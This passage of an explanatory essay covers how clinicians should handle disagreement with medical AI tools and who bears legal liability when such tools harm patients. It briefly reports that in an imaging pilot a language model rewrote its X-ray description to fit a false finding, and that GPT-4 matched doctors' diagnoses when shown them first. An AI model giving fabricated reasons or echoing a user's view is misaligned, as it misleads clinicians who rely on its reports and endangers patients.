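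When a tool's data may be bad, the most useful explanation it can give is probably a list of the inputs that most affected its answer. A doctor who sees "no previous bleeding" near the top of the list can ask the patient whether that is true, without needing to understand how the model combined it with the other inputs.

### Asking another doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose using the tool as a second opinion. If the tool confirms the doctor's diagnosis, she acts on it. If the tool's diagnosis differs too much from hers, she asks another doctor. They call this the rule of disagreement.

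One argument is that two doctors who disagree can explain their reasoning, challenge each other's reading of the evidence and share responsibility for the result. A doctor can't do this with an opaque tool. She can't confirm its answer if she accepts it, or fully explain why it was wrong if she rejects it.

This reasoning is partly out of date, because a doctor can now ask a language model for its reasons and argue with it. But those reasons may be unreliable. In the imaging pilot, Claude Opus 5 rewrote its description of an X-ray to fit a false finding.

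The rule can be more accurate than deferring to the tool. If the second doctor in the first example is also right 80% of the time and makes unrelated mistakes, letting her settle each disagreement raises accuracy to 92.8%, compared with 90% for the tool alone. The hospital would need a second doctor for 26% of its patients. But two doctors often have similar training and read the same record. If the second doctor repeats the first one's answer in more than about a fifth of cases, the rule becomes less accurate than following the tool.

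Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that the rule treats agreement as proof. A doctor and a tool can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or both be wrong, so agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. They argue that if this meant asking another doctor in every case, diagnosis would take longer than it did without AI.

A tool and a doctor can agree and both be wrong, but a third opinion is a poor remedy. A third reader can't outvote them, and would help only by bringing new information, for example by examining the patient again. When a laboratory result is wrong, taking a second blood sample helps more than having another doctor read the first result.

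A second opinion can also come too late. Pozzi and colleagues give the example of a blood clot in the lung, which needs prompt treatment, and add that the second doctor may suggest a third course of action. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) warns that reviews by another physician use a lot of resources and may introduce subjectivity.

Kempt and Nagel also warn in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a summary of their proposal, that a doctor might look at the tool's answer first and adjust her own diagnosis to match. They suggest software that responds only after the doctor has given her diagnosis. This keeps her diagnosis independent, but it can also influence the tool's answer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, GPT-4's list of diagnoses matched the doctor's far more often when the doctor had gone first. The safest arrangement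 is for each to answer without seeing the other's answer.

### Whether a tool can be an authority

Some philosophers deny that AI can be an epistemic authority in medicine, meaning a source doctors should defer to because of its superior knowledge. They argue that medicine's authority rests on knowledge of what causes illness and recovery, while machine learning finds patterns without establishing causes. They conclude that doctors should use AI as an instrument, like a scanner, and make the final judgment themselves.

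The pneumonia model's rule about asthma is the best example in favour of this view, because a doctor who understood asthma would have known not to follow it. London replies that doctors' own knowledge of causes is often fragmentary. A pattern with no known cause can also be the better guide to who is ill, even if it is a poor guide to what would happen under a different treatment. The argument for this view is therefore stronger for treatment than for diagnosis.

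It also doesn't settle what a clinician should do when she and the tool disagree. A doctor doesn't regard a thermometer as an authority, but she usually trusts its reading over how warm the patient's forehead feels to her hand.

Pozzi and colleagues want people to stop asking whether the doctor or the AI tool is the authority. They use the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition, under which an authority gives people a reason to disregard other relevant evidence. They think neither the tool nor the doctor should have that power. Doctors have to weigh the tool's output against everything else they know about the patient, and treating the doctor as the authority wastes what the tool could contribute. They also criticise guidelines that require a human to be able to overrule AI but don't specify when she should.

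### Different kinds of disagreement

Pozzi and colleagues argue that how a doctor should respond to a disagreement with a tool depends on what the disagreement is about. Their example is a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. An imaginary tool recommends a full dose of a blood thinner, but the doctor prefers to give no drug and watch the patient closely. Medical guidelines don't give a definite answer.

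The tool's recommendation may differ from Parker's because the two are based on different evidence. The tool might rely mainly on the scan, while Parker can see that the patient is stable and has heard about a bad experience with blood thinners. Or both may use the same evidence but weight the earlier bleeding differently. The recommendations may also reflect different values. Someone who most wants to avoid another clot would consider a full dose cautious, while someone more worried about a bleed would say the same of giving no drug.

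This distinction is useful because each kind of disagreement needs a different next step:

| The disagreement is about | Useful next step |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Check the fact that only one side had, correct the record and run the tool again |
| Weight | Look for studies of similar patients, or ask a specialist |
| Values | Ask the patient which risk matters more |

Pozzi and colleagues point out that Parker could also give a shorter course of the drug, which takes the tool's advice into account without fully following it. That may be a good choice, but a compromise isn't always safer. A dose too low to prevent another clot could still cause a bleed.

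They reject any standard procedure for all disagreements and would let the response depend on the context, the patient's condition and the doctor's knowledge. This is realistic about medicine, but their own criticism of the overruling guidelines applies here too, because it leaves a lot to a busy doctor's discretion. She will also find it hard to tell what kind of disagreement she has if the tool doesn't show which facts it used.

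### The rules applied to one wrong blood test

Suppose a laboratory mixes up the blood samples of two patients. One is a 75-year-old woman with a clot in her lung and badly damaged kidneys, so her record wrongly shows normal kidney function. The tool recommends a full dose of a blood thinner that the kidneys remove from the body. The drug would build up in her body and could cause serious bleeding.

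In one version of the story, last month's result is on the same screen and shows severe kidney disease, so the doctor has doubts about the dose. In the other, there is no earlier result, the woman doesn't know she has kidney disease, and nothing about her suggests it.

| Rule | Earlier result on the screen | No sign of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to the more accurate source | Gives the full dose, unless she lowers her estimate of the tool's accuracy for this patient | Gives the full dose |
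| Weigh the answer with other evidence | Suspends deference and repeats the blood test | Gives the full dose |
| Trust a validated tool | Gives the full dose, unless she asks whether the validation covers contradictory data | Gives the full dose |
| Require an explanation | Repeats the test if the explanation lists kidney function, but perhaps not if it only highlights the clot | Gives the full dose, with a convincing explanation |
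| Ask another doctor | Asks a colleague, who will probably also notice the earlier result | Gives the full dose, because she and the tool agree |
| Deny the tool authority | Relies on her own reading and repeats the test | Gives the full dose on her own judgment |
| Identify the kind of disagreement | Sees that it concerns evidence and repeats the test | Gives the full dose, because there is no disagreement |

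In the first version, the doctor should repeat the test. The total-evidence account and the question about the kind of disagreement lead most directly to that conclusion. Simple deference can lead to it too, but only if the doctor uses the tool's accuracy for patients with contradictory results instead of its average accuracy.

The second column is the same for every rule. A doctor who ignored the tool would make the same mistake, since she would read the same false result. To catch it, a hospital needs a check that doesn't depend on anyone's suspicion, such as scanning a barcode when staff take the sample or repeating the kidney test before high-risk drugs. Such checks take time and money for every patient, and most patients have correct results, so the checks make sense only where a mistake would be serious.

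### What the patient wants

Even a perfectly accurate prediction doesn't determine the treatment. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would think it safer to wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups accept the prediction, but the first risks overtreating the baby and the second risks undertreating it.

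Holm makes a similar point about a patient he calls Hannah, who might reject a treatment because it would stop her doing something very important to her or because it conflicts with her religion. The statistics don't include these reasons, so the tool's output alone is not enough for a decision. A tool that ranks treatments by how long patients live is built on the assumption that everyone wants a longer life more than a comfortable one. Durán and Jongsma therefore want tools to offer several suitable treatments, with the risks of each, instead of only the most effective.

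The two harms in the formula for unequal costs should reflect the patient's values. Suppose two women each have a predicted 20% chance of a dangerous clot without treatment. The first thinks a clot would be nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment with a blood thinner, so her threshold is 10% and she should take the drug. The second has nearly died from a bleed and thinks a clot would be only twice as bad, so her threshold is 33% and she should not take it.

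Patients can answer questions like these, but they usually can't judge whether the doctor or the tool is more likely to be right. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that this judgment is the doctor's job and that it would be unreasonable to ask patients to make it. Pozzi and colleagues think the doctor also has a duty to be open with the patient about a disagreement over treatment. In practice, the doctor can tell the patient that the software recommends the drug, explain why she is less sure, and ask whether the patient is more afraid of another clot or another bleed.

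## Who answers for the harm: law, policy and juror experiments

If a tool's wrong advice injures a patient, the patient may be able to sue the doctor, the hospital, the software company or all three. In the United States, judges mostly decide such claims under rules that predate medical AI, and doctors bear much of the risk. The largest American doctors' group wants to move more of that risk to software companies and hospitals. In the European Union, a law that applies from 9 December 2026 makes it easier to sue software companies.

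### Negligence, defective products and hospitals

Most claims against clinicians are for negligence. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello explains that the patient has to prove that the clinician owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury.

A doctor breaches her duty if she falls below the standard of care. That standard was traditionally the care a reasonable practitioner in her specialty would provide in similar circumstances, so she could often defend herself by showing that her colleagues did the same. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many courts, instead described the standard as the care that similar providers regard as competent. It added that "it should be no defense that many other providers render similarly deficient care".

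If every doctor in a department accepts a tool's recommended doses without looking at the patient's kidney function, each could defend themselves under the older standard by showing that the others did the same. A court that uses the newer standard could find them all negligent. A radiologist may also fall short of the standard by refusing to use software that finds more cancers, once competent radiologists routinely use it.

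Claims against a software company usually rely on product liability. Law360's *AI in the Operating Room* (2024), an article for device makers, explains the two main kinds. In a design-defect claim, the patient has to show that the design made the product unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury, and usually that a different design would have avoided the danger. In a failure-to-warn claim, the patient argues that the company didn't tell her doctor about a risk or limitation, such as a situation where the device doesn't work.

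Product liability claims over medical AI are hard to bring in the US because it is unclear whether software counts as a product. *Behind the mask*, a 2023 review of AI in eye care, reports that various American courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to developers of healthcare algorithms.

A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence and can also be liable for its own. Medical Economics (2025) lists validating tools, training staff and auditing among a hospital's duties.

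### One miscoded record

Suppose a hospital clerk miscodes a woman's severe kidney disease as kidney stones. Months later she develops a blood clot in her lung. The hospital's prescribing tool works properly, but it relies on that code and recommends a full dose of a blood thinner that the kidneys clear. Her doctor prescribes it, and the woman has a serious bleed.

The claim against the doctor depends on what a competent doctor would have noticed. If last month's blood test was on the same screen and showed failing kidneys, or if competent doctors always check kidney function before giving this drug, she was probably negligent. Following the tool would be a weak defence. A physician who spent two years on expert panels for the Texas Medical Board writes on KevinMD (2026), a site for clinicians' opinions, that reviewers look at what the doctor knew, what she documented and what a reasonably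 prudent doctor would have done. But if nothing about the patient or her record suggested kidney disease, the doctor has a good defence, because negligence law doesn't require her to be right.

The patient's best claim is against the hospital, whose clerk made the original mistake. The hospital could argue that the doctor should have caught the error, but that would only divide the blame. Her claim against the software company is the weakest, since the tool gives the right dose once someone corrects the code. She could still argue that the design was defective because the software never compared the code with her blood tests, or because the screen didn't show what the dose was based on.

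She also has to prove that the dose caused the bleed, usually by showing that this is more likely than not. Some patients bleed even on the right dose. The share of bleeds that the higher dose causes is:

share caused = (risk on the full dose − risk on the lower dose) ÷ risk on the full dose

If 9% of patients like her bleed on the full dose and 3% on the lower one, the higher dose causes two-thirds of the bleeds among patients who take it, and she can probably prove her case. If the figures are 5% and 3%, the higher dose causes only 40% of those bleeds, and she could lose even if everyone agrees the dose was wrong.

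Now suppose the code is correct and the tool recommends the lower dose. The doctor thinks the clot is the greater danger and gives the full dose, and the patient bleeds. The company bears almost no responsibility, and the case depends on the doctor's reasons. A scan showing an unusually large clot, or a specialist's advice, might justify her decision. An unrecorded hunch would be hard to defend, especially if the software logged when she rejected its recommendation. The hospital may still have to pay as the doctor's employer.

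Mello advises hospitals to record each tool's inputs, outputs and version, and the clinician's reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation. In the first version of the case, that record would show that the tool had received the wrong code. Without it, the woman's lawyers might spend years blaming the algorithm.

### What American courts have decided

Few courts have ruled on medical AI, so researchers have looked at older software. Stanford's Scope blog reports that Mello and her colleague Neel Guha analysed more than 800 injury cases involving AI or conventional software, inside and outside healthcare. In 51 of them, software had physically injured someone. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) sorts these into cases about software that hospitals use to manage care, software whose recommendations doctors followed, and software inside medical devices.

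*Lowe v. Cerner* belongs to the first group. A surgeon in Virginia used Cerner's ordering software to request continuous oxygen monitoring for a patient after a gallbladder operation. The patient stopped breathing and suffered brain damage. His side argued that a confusing default in the software had delayed the monitoring. A trial judge ruled for Cerner, but a federal appeals court revived the claim in 2022. The argument resembles one made about the boy who took 38½ antibiotic tablets, whose doctor also overlooked a default.

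Software companies have a strong defence when a clinician makes the final decision. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama involving a tool that screened people for heart abnormalities. The court did not hold the developer liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

The defence is weaker morally than legally if the doctor couldn't see what the software had left out. Stanford HAI, a research institute, gives the example of a man who died of cardiac arrest six weeks after an algorithm assessed him. Several of his relatives had died young of heart disease, but the algorithm didn't use family history. A doctor who knew that could have asked him about his relatives, but one who assumed that a heart-screening tool must include family history would have had no reason to ask.

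Mello's slides use an invented case to show how difficult these claims are. A hospital replaces its nurses' routine sepsis checks with a more accurate AI tool. The tool sends no alert for Mr Park, whose vital signs were already unusual because of his other illnesses and recent surgery, and he dies. His family could argue that he would have lived if the nurses had kept doing the checks. But suppose the checks caught 50 of every 100 sepsis cases and the tool catches 70. If the checks would have caught only five of the 30 cases that the tool misses, there is a one-in-six chance that they would have caught Mr Park's. The family would probably fail to prove that the tool caused his death, although the hospital could still be at fault for telling nurses to rely on the tool alone.

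Secrecy adds to the difficulty. Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen says in an interview reported by Medical Brief that patients may struggle to find out how a tool works or to propose a reasonable alternative design. The doctor, hospital and company may also blame one another.

FDA approval can also block a claim. Since 2008, the Supreme Court has barred many injury claims in state courts over devices that passed the agency's strictest review. *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), a Louisiana case, was about whether the same protection covers devices approved through a less strict route, De Novo. Many AI devices use that route, according to Medical Economics, though the case did not directly involve AI.

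Lawyers disagree about how far the courts have moved since then. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. He was describing AI in general. The law is less settled in medicine, where HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds no clear framework for claims against AI developers. The lawsuits over the TruDi surgical navigation system could help establish one.

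The lack of rulings could also hurt patients. Mello told Stanford Health Policy that lawyers tend to give very conservative advice, which could lead hospitals to avoid tools that would help.

### How contracts move the cost

The contract between a hospital and a software vendor can change who pays. Suppose a jury awards the woman with the miscoded kidney disease $1 million and divides the blame among three defendants. Suppose also that the hospital had promised to indemnify the vendor, meaning it would cover any damages the vendor owed.

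| | Jury's division | After the hospital indemnifies the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| Doctor | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Vendor | $200,000 | $0 |

The woman receives the same amount as long as the hospital can pay. But the vendor pays nothing for a design that the jury thought was partly to blame, so it has less reason to improve that design. A vendor can get a similar result by capping its liability at a fixed sum, such as a year's fees.

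Law360's article advises device makers to consider contract terms that exclude liability for "errors in data processing". A company might rely on such a term even if its own software had misread a correct code. The article also recommends that devices show confidence ratings and cite sources, which would help doctors as well as the companies' legal defense.

An indemnity only moves the cost between two companies, but a disclaimer saying that the doctor makes all medical decisions can help the vendor argue that it owed the patient no duty, as in Alabama. According to KevinMD, the disclaimer can also make things worse for the doctor, because she has agreed in writing that the judgment was hers alone.

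Mello thinks hospitals can bargain for better terms because vendors are competing for customers. She suggests that hospitals ask vendors for indemnification, proof of adequate insurance, help with monitoring, and an agreement that the disclaimers in their terms of use don't apply. A large hospital group may get all of these, but a rural clinic that wants the same software probably has to accept the standard contract.

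### Which decision-support software the FDA regulates

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from the FDA's rules on medical devices. A tool qualifies if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
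- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A calculator that adds up a patient's NEWS points meets all four criteria. A chest X-ray classifier fails the first, and a symptom checker for patients fails the third. The fourth is the hardest to apply to AI, because a doctor can't review the basis for a model's answer if nobody can explain the model.

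The fourth condition matters because it lets the clinician's judgment replace the regulator's review. If she can see why the software recommends a drug, Congress trusts her to reject bad advice. The FDA's 2022 guidance added that clinicians may not have time to check the reasoning in an emergency, and treated software that gives urgent alerts as a device. The agency's January 2026 revision relaxed its approach to tools that give only one recommendation, if only one is medically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions.

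Such a review would help with the miscoded kidney disease only if the screen listed the patient data behind the dose, not just the guideline. Even then, experiments on human review suggest the doctor would sometimes miss the error.

The FDA is considering whether it needs a new framework for devices that use AI. Bettelheim notes that such a framework would not cover all the AI in healthcare, because much of it doesn't meet the definition of a device. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring, because flaws in an opaque system are hard for them to find.

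### European rules on software and oversight

The EU's new Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI, as a product, which settles a question that American courts have struggled with. A patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the company was careless. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, so tools already in use generally stay under the old rules.

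It also makes the patient's case easier to prove. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. When a product is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows they are likely. The company can't use a contract to escape its liability to her.

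These changes would make little difference to the woman with the miscoded record. A clerk's typing error isn't a defect in the software, so she would still have to sue the hospital or the doctor under national law. She would have a much better claim if the clerk had entered the right code and the record system had passed the wrong one to the tool, as happened in England with QRISK2.

Doctors in the EU remain liable for their own carelessness. According to *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, a 2026 review, they are not liable for a device's technical errors, but they must meet a professional standard that nobody has yet developed for AI.

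The EU also has the AI Act, which sets safety requirements that apply before anyone is hurt. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, explain that the Act can influence who pays but does not directly decide it. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that includes many medical devices. Making the doctor a supervisor may also make her easier to blame. The article gives little detail about how to make oversight effective.

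The Act also requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. If a hospital controls a system's input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This second duty could support a complaint about a broken data feed, though one miscoded patient record probably wouldn't be enough.

The original timetable applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready.

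### The American Medical Association's proposal

On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for dividing responsibility among doctors, AI developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, writes that the AMA's main argument is that nobody should expect doctors to prevent every injury the software might cause, because much of how AI is developed and used is outside their control.

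Two weeks later the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. According to Bettelheim, it also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It would hold hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors by products they require doctors to use. The AMA had earlier adopted a similar principle, quoted in Nashville Medical News, that whoever issues a mandate "must be assigned all applicable liability".

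The AMA describes a case of bad data in which an AI system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may be unable to check the inputs.

In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards suggested that boards should hold clinicians, rather than AI makers, responsible for medical errors involving AI, according to Healthcare Brew (2025). The federation compared AI to other tools doctors use for diagnosis or treatment. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, objected that this created a new duty for doctors. Law360 reports that he would place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

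Ehrenfeld's test is sensible, but it doesn't always favour doctors. If the woman's failing kidneys were visible on the screen, her doctor was better placed than the vendor to prevent the bleed. A law that protected every doctor who used a tool "as intended" could leave the woman with no claim against her doctor. The tool was sound, so a claim against its maker would probably fail too. She could still sue the hospital over the clerk's mistake, but only if she found out about it.

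Doctors also need extra protection from liability less than the AMA implies, because negligence law already protects a doctor who had no reasonable way to spot the error. The AMA can reply that being sued is expensive and distressing even for a doctor who wins, and that juries don't always judge reasonableness well once they know how badly things turned out. Experiments with members of the public give some support to the point about juries.

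### How people judge the doctor

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Each person read one of four versions, in which an AI system recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice.

Participants judged the doctor more favourably if she had given standard treatment, and also if she had followed the AI. When the AI recommended standard care, the doctor was therefore safer accepting the advice than rejecting it. When the AI recommended something unusual, rejecting it in favour of standard care gave her no similar protection, because participants favoured her for giving standard care but judged her less favourably for not following the AI.

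The results suggest that people would judge the doctor in the kidney case more harshly for overriding the tool than for following it, even though the patient suffers the same bleed either way. In the first version, she followed advice that looked like standard care for a clot. In the second, she overrode the tool and rejected the standard dose for someone with kidney disease, and both count against her.

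Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested a more common situation. They asked 1,334 American adults to imagine being jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what it had found. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient:

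| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, with information on how often its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In these cases, using AI could hurt the radiologist's defence without clearly helping it. Support for her was 17 percentage points lower in the brain case and 14 points lower in the cancer case when she disagreed with a correct AI flag. Support did not rise significantly when she agreed with an AI that had also missed the illness.

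Information about false alarms removed the extra blame in the brain case. In the cancer case the reduction was small and could have been due to chance. A hospital that keeps good records of a tool's errors would therefore give its radiologists some protection in court, though how much seems to depend on the illness.

Participants in both studies read a short description on their own, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with others as jurors would in a trial, so the percentages are a poor forecast of verdicts. The differences between groups are more reliable because the researchers assigned people at random. Like real jurors, participants always knew that the patient had been harmed, which the radiologist could not have known when she looked at the scan.

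Those differences could encourage defensive medicine. Suppose AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist thinks are clear, and four of those patients have cancer. If she overrides every flag, she may face four lawsuits in which the AI's warning is evidence against her. If she follows every flag, 96 people have unnecessary tests, and few of them will sue. The extra tests could still be worthwhile, since a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary test, but fear of a lawsuit would encourage her to order them even if they weren't.

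In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, a 2025 interview study, three of 20 professionals worried about the legal consequences of not following a tool, and two thought AI could help them legally by documenting the reasons for a decision. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, also based on interviews, a psychiatrist expected to take the blame for a patient's suicide even if a machine had misjudged the risk, because "the doctor is still supposed to be overseeing it".

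### Blaming the last person in the chain

There are good moral reasons to hold the last clinician responsible. She can examine the patient, which the software can't, and she is often the only person who could still prevent the injury. If she knew somebody else would always take the blame, she might look less carefully. Patients also need someone who can explain what happened, and a vendor in another state is unlikely to do that.

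But people usually deserve blame only for what they could have known and controlled. Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that buys an accurate tool and limits its doctors to checking the output. Because checking is quicker than a full assessment, the clinic gives each doctor more patients. Soon the doctors have so little time that they approve almost everything. When the tool is wrong, the doctor has signed off on the decision, even though the clinic designed her job so that she couldn't check it properly.

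Giorgetti and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for someone in this position, who absorbs blame that partly belongs to the hospital or the manufacturer. A doctor could tell the clinic she needs more time, and she would share some responsibility if she never complained. But complaining is much easier for a senior doctor than for a new nurse.

Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, described this pressure in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026). An elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged possible sepsis. The nurse in charge told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and realised that her kidneys couldn't remove the extra fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The nurse in charge told him to go ahead because of the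 alert, but he refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The alert may have been correct, since the woman could have had sepsis. The danger came from a protocol that turned the alert into an order with no check for kidney problems. If Hart had obeyed and she had been harmed, he would have been the one who gave the fluids, and "I was told to" would have been a poor excuse because he had seen the catheter. But the people who wrote the protocol could have prevented the problem for every dialysis patient, and it would be unfair for them to escape blame because a nurse acted last. The hospital declined to discuss the case and said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment.

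Other policies put less direct pressure on staff. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser says its care teams still make the decisions. A duty to evaluate an alert is much easier to defend than a duty to obey it, and if Mitchell's estimate is right, these alerts are correct far more often than those from Epic's sepsis models. The policy becomes unfair if the hospital provides too few nurses to follow it and then blames one of them for arriving late.

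Clinicians also need to know what the hospital expects of them. When UC Davis Health introduced a chest sensor called BioButton in 2023, nurses asked how quickly they had to respond to its alerts. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, says managers had few clear answers. A nurse in that position can't tell whether finishing with another patient first is good judgment or a breach of duty. The hospital dropped the sensor after a trial of about a year because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitors.

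These accounts come from a few nurses who chose to speak to a journalist, so they don't show how common such pressure is. They do suggest that it is fairer to assign blame by what each party controlled than by who touched the patient last. In Hart's case, the hospital controlled the protocol, and Hart controlled only whether to follow it. If a hospital wants its nurses to answer for that choice, it has to give them time to examine the patient, and it must not punish them for refusing an order when they have a good reason.
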